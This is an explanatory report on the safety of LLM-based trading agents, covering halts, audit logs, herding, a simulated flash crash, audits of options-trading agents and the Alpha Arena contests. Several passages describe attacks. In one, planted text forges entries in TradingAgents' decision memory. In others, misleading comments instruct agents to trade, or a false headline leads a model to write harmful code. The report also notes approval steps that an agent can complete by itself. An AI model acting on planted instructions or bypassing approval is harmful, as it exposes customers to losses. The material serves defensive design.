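The agent should have no tool for switching itself back on. Before restarting it, a person should find out what caused the stop, check the agent's record of its positions against the broker's and deal with any open orders. In a firm, someone other than the strategy's owner could give permission to restart. The agent could then need approval for its first orders. Claude Code similarly goes back to asking the user when its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress.

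### When the halt is automatic

An automatic halt takes the first step, blocking new orders, without waiting for a person. In the design that Wang and Saxena tested in a simulated market, the halt freezes new orders from agents for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three standard deviations within 60 seconds. The standard deviation measures how much the price usually moves in a calm minute. If it is 5 cents for XYZ, a fall of more than 15 cents triggers the halt.

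Halting an agent whenever a stock falls by three standard deviations in a minute can stop trading when nothing is wrong. If price changes followed a normal distribution, a fall that large would occur in about 0.135 per cent of minutes. A US trading day has 390 minutes, so one stock would trigger about one halt every two trading days. Real prices have more extreme moves than a normal distribution predicts. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations makes false halts rarer, but lets the agent trade further into a real fall.

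A separate limit in the same design stops an agent that loses more than 3 per cent of a full position, which is $60 if a full position is $2,000. The stopped agent keeps its shares, because automatic sales by many agents can push the price down and trigger more sales.

This conflicts with the earlier advice to let an agent reduce its position after a loss. That advice works when one account holds a falling stock, but not when hundreds of agents sell the same stock at once. A compromise is to block the agent's sales during the ten-minute halt and let the customer sell by hand.

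A halt also has to deal with orders already at the broker. If the agent has an open order to buy XYZ at $49, freezing only new orders would still let that purchase go through if the price fell to $49. The halt could cancel such purchases but keep the orders that protect existing positions. Trading can resume automatically after a short price halt, but a person should have to restart the agent after it reaches a loss limit.

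### The log behind a trade

Someone has to investigate after a bad trade, but the broker's record shows what the agent bought and at what price, not why. For example, the customer might have approved the order when the agent used an old $10 price to buy 100 shares of XYZ.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Customer's instruction, full prompt and model version | the customer asked for $1,000 of XYZ |
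| Tool results, with sources and times | the price feed returned $10, from before the reverse split |
| Proposed order | 100 shares at the market price |
| Result of each check | the gate valued the order at $5,000 and requested approval |
| Approval screen and answer | the screen showed the agent's estimate of $1,000, and the customer approved |
| Broker's order number and fills | 100 shares filled at about $50 |

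The customer looks as if they agreed to spend $5,000, judging by the last record and the word "approved", but the full log shows that the screen gave them the wrong cost. The log should therefore store what the customer saw as well as their answer.

The surrounding program, not the model, should write this log and store it where the agent can't change it. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents adds text from the model to a file of past decisions, and that the model can reproduce the marker that separates entries. Text planted by an attacker could therefore create a false past decision, which the agent would read in later runs.

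Robinhood states in the employee agreement that it keeps the prompts, output, memory and actions of its in-app agent. With an outside agent, the broker receives the tool calls, but the prompt and reasoning may be stored on the customer's computer or by the model's provider. Reconstructing a trade then requires records from several places, with order numbers and clocks that match across them. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the finance professor Sury writes that US regulators have signalled that existing record-keeping duties also apply to AI-driven work.

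### Whether a person should approve every trade

Sury argues that the investment firms that use AI well let it read, draft and flag problems but leave decisions to people. At Bridgewater, for instance, portfolio managers must sign off on any trade the system suggests. These managers are professionals with time to examine a suggestion, unlike a customer who gets a notification at work.

The opposing argument is based on how little people can review. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) discusses a proposal by Ang, Azimbayev and Kim for about fifty agents that would build portfolios and continuously review one another's work. They argue that an opportunity may have gone by the time an investment committee meets. According to the article, however, reviewing agents tend to endorse one another's output, especially when they share a model, and portfolios built by language models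 do worse in volatile markets. Human review may therefore be most necessary in volatile markets, when people have the least time to respond.

Whether a person should approve every order depends more on the number of orders than either side's general argument suggests. A customer whose agent trades three times a month loses little by approving each one, and may catch a misunderstanding that no program can detect. If the agent can trade every minute, requiring approval for each order will probably produce either a long queue or careless approvals. The customer would then do better to approve the strategy and any unusual orders, and let code enforce the limits on the rest. Anthropic argues for automatic checks but similarly advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

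## When many agents trade the same market

Suppose 1,000 customers each hold 40 shares of XYZ at $50, and all their agents read the same false report that regulators are investigating the company. Each agent decides to sell. Every order is worth $2,000, so every policy gate allows it, but together the agents put 40,000 shares on the market within a few minutes. Buyers of a heavily traded stock would absorb that easily. In a small company's shares, the price could fall sharply, and the last customers to sell would get much less than $50. The gates can't detect this because each one has data on only one account.

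### Why the orders arrive together

Trading agents have more in common than human investors, who react to bad news at different speeds and sometimes ignore it or buy. Of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, all used past prices, 14 used news and 12 used company filings. Twelve used a model from the GPT-4 family, though some of the released code now runs newer models. Amateur developers add to the overlap because they tend to rely on the same few free data feeds.

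Many customers will also give their agents similar instructions, such as "protect my savings." When the models in Wang and Saxena's decision tests sold in response to a headline, they nearly always sold the whole position.

Agents that share nothing else then affect one another through the price. Each sale lowers the price, so an agent that never read the report may sell because the stock is falling.

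Conventional trading programs amplified a fall in this way during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, and most of that fall took only minutes. A five-second automatic pause in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices had largely recovered within half an hour.

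### Evidence that models decide alike

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which language models played roles such as value investor, momentum trader and market maker. The models kept to their roles even when this lost money. Agents with similar prompts can therefore trade alike, and Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might also respond similarly to the same conditions.

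In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the models' decisions are. They gave seven models 64 market situations that varied in the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the price gap explained, since buying an underpriced stock moves the price toward its true value. They then compared the rest of the trades across all 21 pairs of models.

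The leftover trades were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so using models from several companies may add less variety than it seems to. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the statistics are less certain than they look. The leftover trades also include sensible reactions, such as two models both buying after a favourable analyst report.

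Correlation matters because independent errors mostly cancel out in a large group, but shared errors do not. If σ² is the variance of one agent's leftover trades and ρ is the average correlation between agents, the variance of the average over *N* agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues put the variance for a single model at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48. With eight models, the variance of the average would fall to about 0.003 if they were independent, but with the measured correlation it falls only to about 0.011. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.010.

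Agents that share a model can be even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of forecasters that used the same model. By the formula above, averaging ten such forecasters reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.4 independent ones. The paper attributes much of this correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. In two sizes of the open model Tulu 3, this step raised the correlation by 0.24 and 0.28.

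Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a study from the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments using language models. The models relied mainly on their own private information and followed the crowd less than people do, though suitable guidance could make them herd. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested models in a type of experimental market where people typically create bubbles. The models traded close to the asset's true value, but their final portfolio values were more alike than people's.

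These results are compatible because herding means copying other traders, and agents that ignore one another will still sell together if they read the same report and reason about it in the same way. Each participant in the Federal Reserve experiments had private information, whereas customers' agents mostly read the same public news.

### Agreement on true and false information

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which similar decisions were sometimes an advantage. The true value of a single asset started at $100, rose to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the researchers gradually replaced them with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model. The more agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value.

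The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every trade had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments only 68 per cent of Gemini's trades did, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's, although Sonnet was the most capable of the three.

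The misleading comments combined false information with an instruction to the agents to trade on the lower estimate. The test had only three runs per condition.

### A simulated flash crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested whether a few hundred agents could cause a flash crash, and which controls would prevent it. Their market trades one stock, with a true value of $100, for an hour. Every second, the price changes by

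λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount.

The factor λ starts at $0.0004 per share, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. λ can rise fivefold when the price has been swinging, because liquidity tends to fall in volatile markets. The same sale then lowers the price by 60 cents. Value traders push the price back toward $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it is below that level and selling at the same rate when it is above.

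Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor. It decides whether to trade every 240 seconds, the same interval as TradingAgents, and the agents start at different times. The chance that an agent buys or sells comes from the earlier decision tests, in which Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini all usually sold in response to the false report of an SEC investigation. Without a headline, Luna never traded and the other two sold mainly when they were already losing money, though Gemini also bought after some falls.

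One of three shocks begins after ten minutes.

| Shock | What happens | Fall with no agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | the false report reaches each agent with a probability of 14 in 15 | 0.1% |
| Large sale | an outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% |
| Outside crash | an outside seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% |

The last column follows almost directly from the rules, because the price settles where value traders buy as fast as others sell. A sale of 120,000 shares over 600 seconds is 200 shares a second, and value traders buy that many when the price is $2.50 below $100. In the outside crash, the rate is 733 shares a second, and the price settles $9.17 below $100.

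Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares, but they can sell them within one 240-second cycle. If 14 in 15 agents sell, they sell 467 shares a second, enough to cause a gap of $5.83. The average fall in the simulation was larger, about 9.6 per cent, because each agent's 300 shares arrive in one block and λ rises as the price starts to swing.

Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash. The headline caused a crash in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150 and 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed with all three models. With 400 agents, the price usually recovered within minutes, but the investors had lost 5.2 per cent of their holdings by selling near the bottom. An attacker who sold the stock short before posting the headline could have profited without hacking any agents.

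Agents can also destabilise the market without an attacker. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the large sale turned into a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs, because the first fall left the agents with losing positions and they began to sell too. In the outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, and 800 deepened it to 23.7 per cent. Gemini agents did less damage because they bought some of the falling shares, and Luna agents had no effect on either shock.

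The results that depend on price are less precise than those for the headline, because the researchers had only nine answers from each model for each market situation. When they resampled those answers, the 17.3 per cent figure stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent, but the share of runs with 800 Gemini agents in which the large sale became a crash ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Which controls stopped the crash

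The researchers tested three controls that work outside the model: the ten-minute automatic halt from the previous section, hard limits, and a rule that an agent needs a second source before it acts on a headline. The hard limits are the previous section's 3 per cent loss limit and a cap of 300 shares on each position. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
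|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt is the most useful single control because it works whatever the reason for the fall. With hard limits alone, 6 per cent of the headline runs still crashed, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. Requiring a second source does not prevent sales made in response to the price. When this check failed and let the headline through to half of the 400 agents, 88 per cent of runs crashed, but no runs crashed when the halt and the hard limits were also on.

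The simulation's results also depend heavily on the loss limit stopping an agent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss that sold at the same 3 per cent loss, each wave of sales triggered the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The automatic halt did not help in the outside crash because the stop-loss orders bypassed it, and all 150 runs collapsed. Real customers buy at different prices and choose different stop levels, which would probably weaken this chain of sales, but a broker should still be wary of giving every agent the same default stop-loss.

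The researchers tested whether a halt would trap investors in a stock whose true value had fallen, by lowering that value by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held the stock. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value.

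A drawback of the controls is that the halt can also stop the agents on quiet days, because their own trades move the price. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. With this trigger and the hard limits both on, the deepest fall was never more than 1.5 percentage points worse than in a market without agents.

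### Why the exchange did not pause trading

US exchanges already have a trading pause for single stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the version for large stocks that Wang and Saxena simulated, the price can't move more than 5 per cent away from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The fake headline did not trigger this pause in any of the 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the five-minute average falls along with the price. Suppose the price is $100 for one minute and then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes. The average is then $96.80 and the limit, 5 per cent below that, is $91.96, so the price has fallen 8 per cent without reaching the limit.

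The pause helped more in the outside crash, which was faster. It started about twice per run and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent, still more than the 9.2 per cent fall without agents. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and exchanges usually allow smaller stocks a wider band than 5 per cent, so a real pause might start even less often.

### Changing the assumptions

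Wang and Saxena also varied the market and the agents, mostly using the DeepSeek decision rates. The first two columns of figures show the share of headline runs that crashed, and the last shows the average deepest fall in the outside crash.

| Setting | Headline, 200 agents | Headline, 400 agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
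| Each agent on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

Timing made the biggest difference to the headline crash. Real agents do not all take 240 seconds, and when each had its own cycle, only 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents crashed, though 97 per cent of runs with 600 agents still did. Splitting each sale into smaller orders had a similar effect. With four orders per sale, no run with 200 agents crashed after the headline, but every run with 400 or more did.

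Faster agents made the outside crash worse because they sold again before the value traders could absorb the earlier sales. A developer who speeds up the model to protect one customer may therefore increase the risk to everyone. In every setting tested, the halt and hard limits together kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of what it would have been without agents.

Most runs used fixed probabilities instead of calling a model for every decision, so the researchers also tested the market with live answers from Luna. The headline caused a crash in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and 5 of 5 with 400, the same as with the fixed probabilities.

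### How many real agents this would take

The simulated stock is easy to move, since selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 per cent. Deeper markets need more agents to cause a crash. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every headline run. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 is about 1 per cent of the agentic accounts that Robinhood reported in September.

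That comparison overstates how close the danger is, because the simulated agents hold much more money than the real ones. Each holds $30,000 of a single stock, while Robinhood's agentic accounts held roughly $1,200 to $1,700 on average in October. Together, 1,500 simulated agents hold $45 million, equal to about 18 per cent of the $250 million in all of Robinhood's agentic accounts. At least 26,000 average accounts, all fully invested in the same stock, would have to sell to match that amount. A crash in a large company's shares is therefore unlikely at the present scale. A crash is more plausible in an obscure stock that becomes popular on social media, and the risk will grow if customers give their agents more money.

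A simulation of one stock also can't show whether a crash would spread to others. In 2010 the fall began in index futures and reached individual shares because traders who bought the cheap futures sold shares at the same time. Agents could spread a crash in other ways, for example by selling one stock to cover a loss in another. Options can spread it too, since dealers who sell options to agents often buy or sell the underlying stock to protect themselves.

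The simulation also simplifies the other traders' behaviour. The value traders know that the stock is worth $100, and they always have the money and the willingness to trade. In 2010 many firms switched off their programs and left the market. If firms did that again, a real crash could be deeper than the simulated one. But professional traders might learn to spot a wave of agent sales and buy sooner, which would make the crash shallower.

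### Warnings from regulators and the case for variety

Central banks and market supervisors are worried about the same mechanism. In *Agents of change*, a June speech at a European Central Bank forum, Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England warned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also noted that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank of England is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

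The Dutch markets supervisor AFM lists correlated models and common data sources among the structural weaknesses of markets. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) asks whether today's market infrastructure is still suitable for increasingly autonomous models, a reasonable question given how the exchange pause performed in the simulation. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents, according to Wang and Saxena.

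These warnings rest on simulations and past crashes, not on observed harm from language-model agents. Agents could also make markets more stable. Crashes happen when many traders sell and few buy, so agents that buy when others sell would add liquidity when it is scarcest. Lopez-Lira's agents could act as value investors and market makers when prompted to. In Wang and Saxena's market, doubling the number of value traders roughly halved the fall in the outside crash, both with and without agents.

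But variety helps only if it includes enough agents that hold or buy during a fall. The "five types of investor" in the earlier table were a long-term saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree and a day trader. Giving Luna these roles reduced its sales after the headline from 77 to 53 per cent, because the savers and value investors held their shares. But the roles also added momentum traders, who sell when prices fall. With a single prompt, 400 Luna agents never turned the large sale into a crash, but with the five roles they did so in every run.

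There is also little reason to expect a useful variety of models to appear by itself. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm or customer has an incentive to choose the most capable model, even if the market as a whole would be safer with a mixture.

Brokers could measure how similarly real agents trade without running another simulation. Standard measures of herding, such as the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure that Ren and colleagues mention, estimate how much more often traders in a group buy or sell the same stock in the same period than chance would predict. A broker with 200,000 agentic accounts has the records to calculate this, and could also check whether agents that use the same model sell within the same few minutes.

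## Which safeguards deployed agents have, and what has gone wrong

Few trading agents have more than a handful of the checks described so far. Wang and Saxena found this in two audits, one of academic designs and one of options-trading systems that brokers and developers have released. The public record of agents trading with real money is short, and in the best-known contests most accounts lost money.

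### Academic designs and their code

For *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena selected, from 127 papers, the 15 that described a distinct trading agent in enough detail to assess. Two experts rated each design on nine measures, four about market shocks and five about attacks. They relied only on what each paper described, so a rating of "no credit" doesn't prove that a running system lacks the control.

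Of the 60 ratings for market shocks, 39 gave no credit and none gave full credit. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Of the 75 ratings for attacks, 9 gave full credit, in each case because the design lacked the part an attacker would target. MarketSenseAI, for example, got full credit for protecting its memory because it has no long-term memory.

Seven of the 15 designs had an official code release. Wang and Saxena had Claude Sonnet 5.5 inspect each release three times and ran a program that searched the code for orders and risk limits. They reread the relevant lines wherever the inspections disagreed. None of the releases enforced a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a number that the model fills in on its report. FinAgent has stop-loss code, but in a strategy that the program never runs.

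Four of the seven releases lacked a component that their paper or documentation describes. For example, QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contained neither.

These releases are research prototypes that output decisions or run tests on past prices. None contains code that sends orders to a broker, so nobody loses money from a missing stop-loss until someone adds that code. Some people probably will, since TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

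Connecting a broker would also make other weaknesses more serious. ContestTrade and FinRobot run code written by the model on the user's computer without isolating it. A planted headline could lead the model to write harmful code, which would run on a machine that may hold the key to a brokerage account.

### Options-trading systems in use

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, from October 2026, covers systems much closer to real trading. Wang and Saxena searched GitHub for options agents and found 215 projects that met their criteria. Developers had created 198 of them in 2026, including 129 in the two weeks around a programming contest run by the broker Alpaca. Three-quarters of the projects had no stars on GitHub.

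The researchers then scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. The sample included every broker interface they found, two academic systems, every open-source project with at least 20 stars, and nine less popular projects chosen for their varied designs.

| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade with no mandatory human step | Can reach unlimited loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model |
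|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, fewer stars | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Ten of the 22 systems enforce a pre-trade limit, but six of those are little-used projects that the researchers picked by hand. Among the broker interfaces and more popular projects, only four of the 15 enforce one. Of the 13 systems that can take positions with unlimited potential loss, four cap the size of an order, but a cap on the number of contracts doesn't bound the loss on an uncovered call. Only four of the 22 systems calculate an order's largest possible loss and enforce a limit on it.

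Of the 17 systems that can trade without a person, ten have no approval step. The other seven have one, but the agent can complete it itself, it is off by default, or a setting removes it. Robinhood's agents, for example, skip approval if the customer asks them to. Only three systems require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration: those of Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, and a small project for crypto options.

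None of the 26 systems authenticates the sources of the text its agent reads, and none compares market data with an independent feed. In most of these systems, a small enough order based on a false report will pass every check. Only five of the 22 systems that can place orders have monitoring with a kill switch that works outside the model. Banks may be no better prepared. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models.

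### How to read the scores

The options audit counts a safeguard as absent if no public document describes it, so a broker that checks every order but doesn't mention this in the documents for its agent interface gets no credit. US rules require brokers with market access to check orders against credit limits and for obvious errors before sending them on, so some brokers that scored nothing for pre-trade limits probably have them. Those limits may still be far looser than a customer with a $10,000 account would want.

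The scores can also be too generous, because a documented safeguard counts as present even if a user has switched it off. One person scored the initial systems, and a language model helped score the 13 added later. The researchers report no measure of agreement between scorers, so a second scorer might change some ratings near the line between full and partial credit.

Partial credit usually means the safeguard is an instruction to the model or an optional setting. Eight systems rely on an instruction to the model to check their sources. Lumibot, one of the most popular open-source platforms in the audit, got partial credit on 17 of the 18 safeguards and full credit on none.

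Instructions in the prompt can change how an agent trades. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, adding one rule about holding cash to the prompt reduced the share of an agent's account in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. But an attacker's text can override a rule in the prompt, though not a limit set in code.

### Controls that exist but do not run

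Webull's agent interface includes code that limits the value and quantity of an order. Neither of the two functions that check option orders calls that code, so the limits don't apply to option orders. Similarly, Knight Capital's $2 million account limit was not connected to the software that sent its orders in 2012. A tester could find such a fault by sending an oversized order to a practice account, but not by reading a list of features.

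Schwab-mcp, an open-source tool that connects agents to Charles Schwab accounts, normally asks a person to approve orders, but a user can turn this off with one option when starting the program. The tool also lets an agent sell options without checking whether the account holds anything to cover them. The agent's potential losses then depend on what Schwab allows that customer to trade.

A broker's rules can also be unclear. Robinhood's support article describes agents as only buying options, but its order tool also accepts some sales backed by shares or cash. If an agent sells a cash-backed put with a $50 strike, the account may have to buy 100 shares for $5,000 while the stock is collapsing. The possible loss is limited, but it can be much larger than the price of an option the agent buys.

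Robinhood and Alpaca refuse uncovered sales by any agent, whatever its code allows. An agent running the same open-source code can therefore lose a limited amount at Alpaca and an unlimited amount at another broker. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers approve agents separately from their owners and exclude uncovered sales. This would remove the risk of unlimited loss from six of the eight broker interfaces without any change to the agents.

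Popularity is a poor guide to safety in this group. The two systems with the most safeguards each enforce eight of the 18, but have zero and three stars on GitHub. In one of them, alpaca-options-agent, ordinary code selects acceptable trades and the model can only decline them. No broker interface enforces more than three safeguards outside the model.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In autumn 2025, Nof1 gave six models the same prompts and $10,000 each to trade crypto for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* lists the results.

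| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Together the models lost $16,829, or 28 per cent of the money. Each of the six made a profit on only 25 to 30 per cent of its trades. A trader who profits on 30 per cent of trades can still break even if the average gain is 2.3 times the average loss, and Qwen must have exceeded that ratio to finish ahead.

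Nof1 reported that trading costs dominated the results of early runs, because the agents kept taking small, quick gains that fees erased. In the final results, fees mattered more for Qwen than for Gemini. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and would have made about $3,886 without them. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, less than a quarter of what it lost, so most of its loss came from the trades themselves.

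The set-up made trading difficult for the models. They received only numerical market data, which Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says language models don't handle well, and could take only a narrow range of actions. An agent with news, company accounts and better tools might have done better.

Nof1 then ran four contests at once for eight models, with $10,000 per model in each. One contest told the models how their rivals were doing, and another had them use high leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that after two weeks only six of the 32 accounts were in profit and about a third of the combined $320,000 had been lost. With the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the models traded tokens that track the share prices of US technology companies, not the shares themselves. Costs and liquidity could therefore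 differ from those in an ordinary brokerage account.

Another season, in which models can search the web and take several steps before trading, had not started by late November 2026. The models in the earlier contests are now about a year old, so their results are weak evidence of how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would trade.

### Why the rankings mean little

The 32 accounts provide much less evidence than 32 separate experiments would, because they covered the same two weeks and the same few companies. If technology stocks fall, most accounts that hold them lose money at the same time.

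Even a skilled trader needs a long record to stand out from luck. Suppose an agent beats the market by *e* percentage points a year on average, and the gap between its return and the market's has a standard deviation of *v* points a year. If the yearly gaps are independent, the average gap reaches twice its standard error after about

(2*v* / *e*)² years.

With *e* = 5 and *v* = 20, that is 64 years. Even an enormous advantage of 20 points a year would take four years. Two weeks of leveraged crypto trading is therefore too short to identify the best model, but a 63 per cent loss in an account does show that nothing prevented a loss of that size.

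Contests with many entrants also produce winners by chance. If each of ten models had a 30 per cent chance of finishing in profit, and their results were independent, at least one would do so 97 per cent of the time. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle compared 11 such contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a longer contest in which ten models each started with $100,000 and traded currencies, metals and a share index on live prices for six weeks. The announcement doesn't specify whether the money was real. Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9 per cent for Qwen to a loss of 15.1 per cent for DeepSeek, which had come second in the first Alpha Arena. The model versions and markets differed, so this is weak evidence that DeepSeek got worse at trading,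 but it shows how little one contest predicts about the next. Trading more often did not reliably help. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude had some of the larger losses.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models on live market data for 50 days and found that models with high scores on LMArena, a popular chatbot ranking, did not necessarily trade better.

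Barton and colleagues' crypto agents produced the largest records. In their 21-day event with real money, the software called the model 7.5 million times, about 100 times per agent per day. Neither these agents nor the later ones that traded leveraged contracts showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. The later agents also lost money and did worse than a matched group of retail traders. Barton and colleagues have since retracted three of their earlier results, so early findings may be unreliable even when they come from a very large dataset.

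### Model errors, stolen access and faulty set-ups

When an agent's account loses money, the model may have traded badly, someone may have used the account without permission, or a person may have set up the system incorrectly. These problems need different remedies. For example, protecting the account's keys doesn't stop a model from trading too much.

| Cause | Documented case | Loss reported | Missing check |
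|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | ChatGPT in the first Alpha Arena | $6,267 of $10,000 | a working drawdown limit |
| Model error | frequent small trades in early Alpha Arena runs | fees erased the gains | a cap on orders or fees |
| Exposed access | FinRobot and FinAgent reveal keys to data services | none | keeping keys out of prompts and logs |
| Faulty set-up | Webull's order limits don't apply to options | none | a test with an oversized option order |

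The losses in the contests are the clearest examples of model error, since the models chose the trades and kept control of their accounts. A rule that closed all positions after a 20 per cent loss would have ended ChatGPT's run with roughly $8,000 instead of $3,733. A version that measured the loss from the account's peak could also have helped the winners, Qwen and DeepSeek. Both had doubled their money by 27 October but finished with $12,232 and $10,489, falls of about 39 and 48 per cent from that level. They would have stopped at around $16,000 if the rule had not been triggered earlier. A sudden price move could make these amounts lower, and the rule would sometimes close an account just before it recovered.

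The code audit found exposed keys, but Wang and Saxena report no theft. When FinRobot fails to download a company filing, it passes the model an error message that includes its access token. FinAgent prints its market-data key on the screen. A thief couldn't trade with either key, but a developer who handled a brokerage key the same way could lose the whole account.

An investigator can often separate these causes by comparing the broker's records with the agent's log. If the broker received an order that the agent's program never sent, someone else probably had access to the account. If the program sent exactly what the model generated, the model made the error, though a false news report or a hidden instruction may have prompted it. If a limit should have blocked the order and didn't, whoever set up or tested the limit is also at fault.

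Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous agent trading options. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of these systems are less than a year old and customers' losses normally stay private. Human traders have already shown how such a loss can happen. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped 18 per cent, a fund that had sold uncovered options told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more. The fund had no limit on its largest possible loss, and most options agents also lack one.

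### How far to trust a reported profit

Most published profits come from backtests, which replay a strategy on past prices. A survey by Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of 80 tests of full trading systems included trading costs. They collected the studies in two rounds, the first ending in early March 2026 and the second in September.

| What the study reported | First round, 19 studies | Second round, 61 studies | All 80 |
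|---|---|---|---|
| Trading costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| A proper split between earlier and later data | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| How it chose stocks and handled ones that disappeared | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| How orders execute | 11 | 36 | 47 |

Trading costs can turn a profit into a loss. If an agent buys and sells with its whole account every day, and each purchase or sale costs 0.1 per cent, then after 250 trading days the account will hold about 61 per cent (0.998²⁵⁰) of what it would have held without costs. A 20 per cent gain in a backtest that ignores costs would become a loss of about 27 per cent.

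A developer who adjusts a strategy on the same years used to test it tends to find one that fits those years by luck. Testing only on companies that still exist today leaves out the ones that went bankrupt, which makes buying a stock after its price falls look safer than it was.

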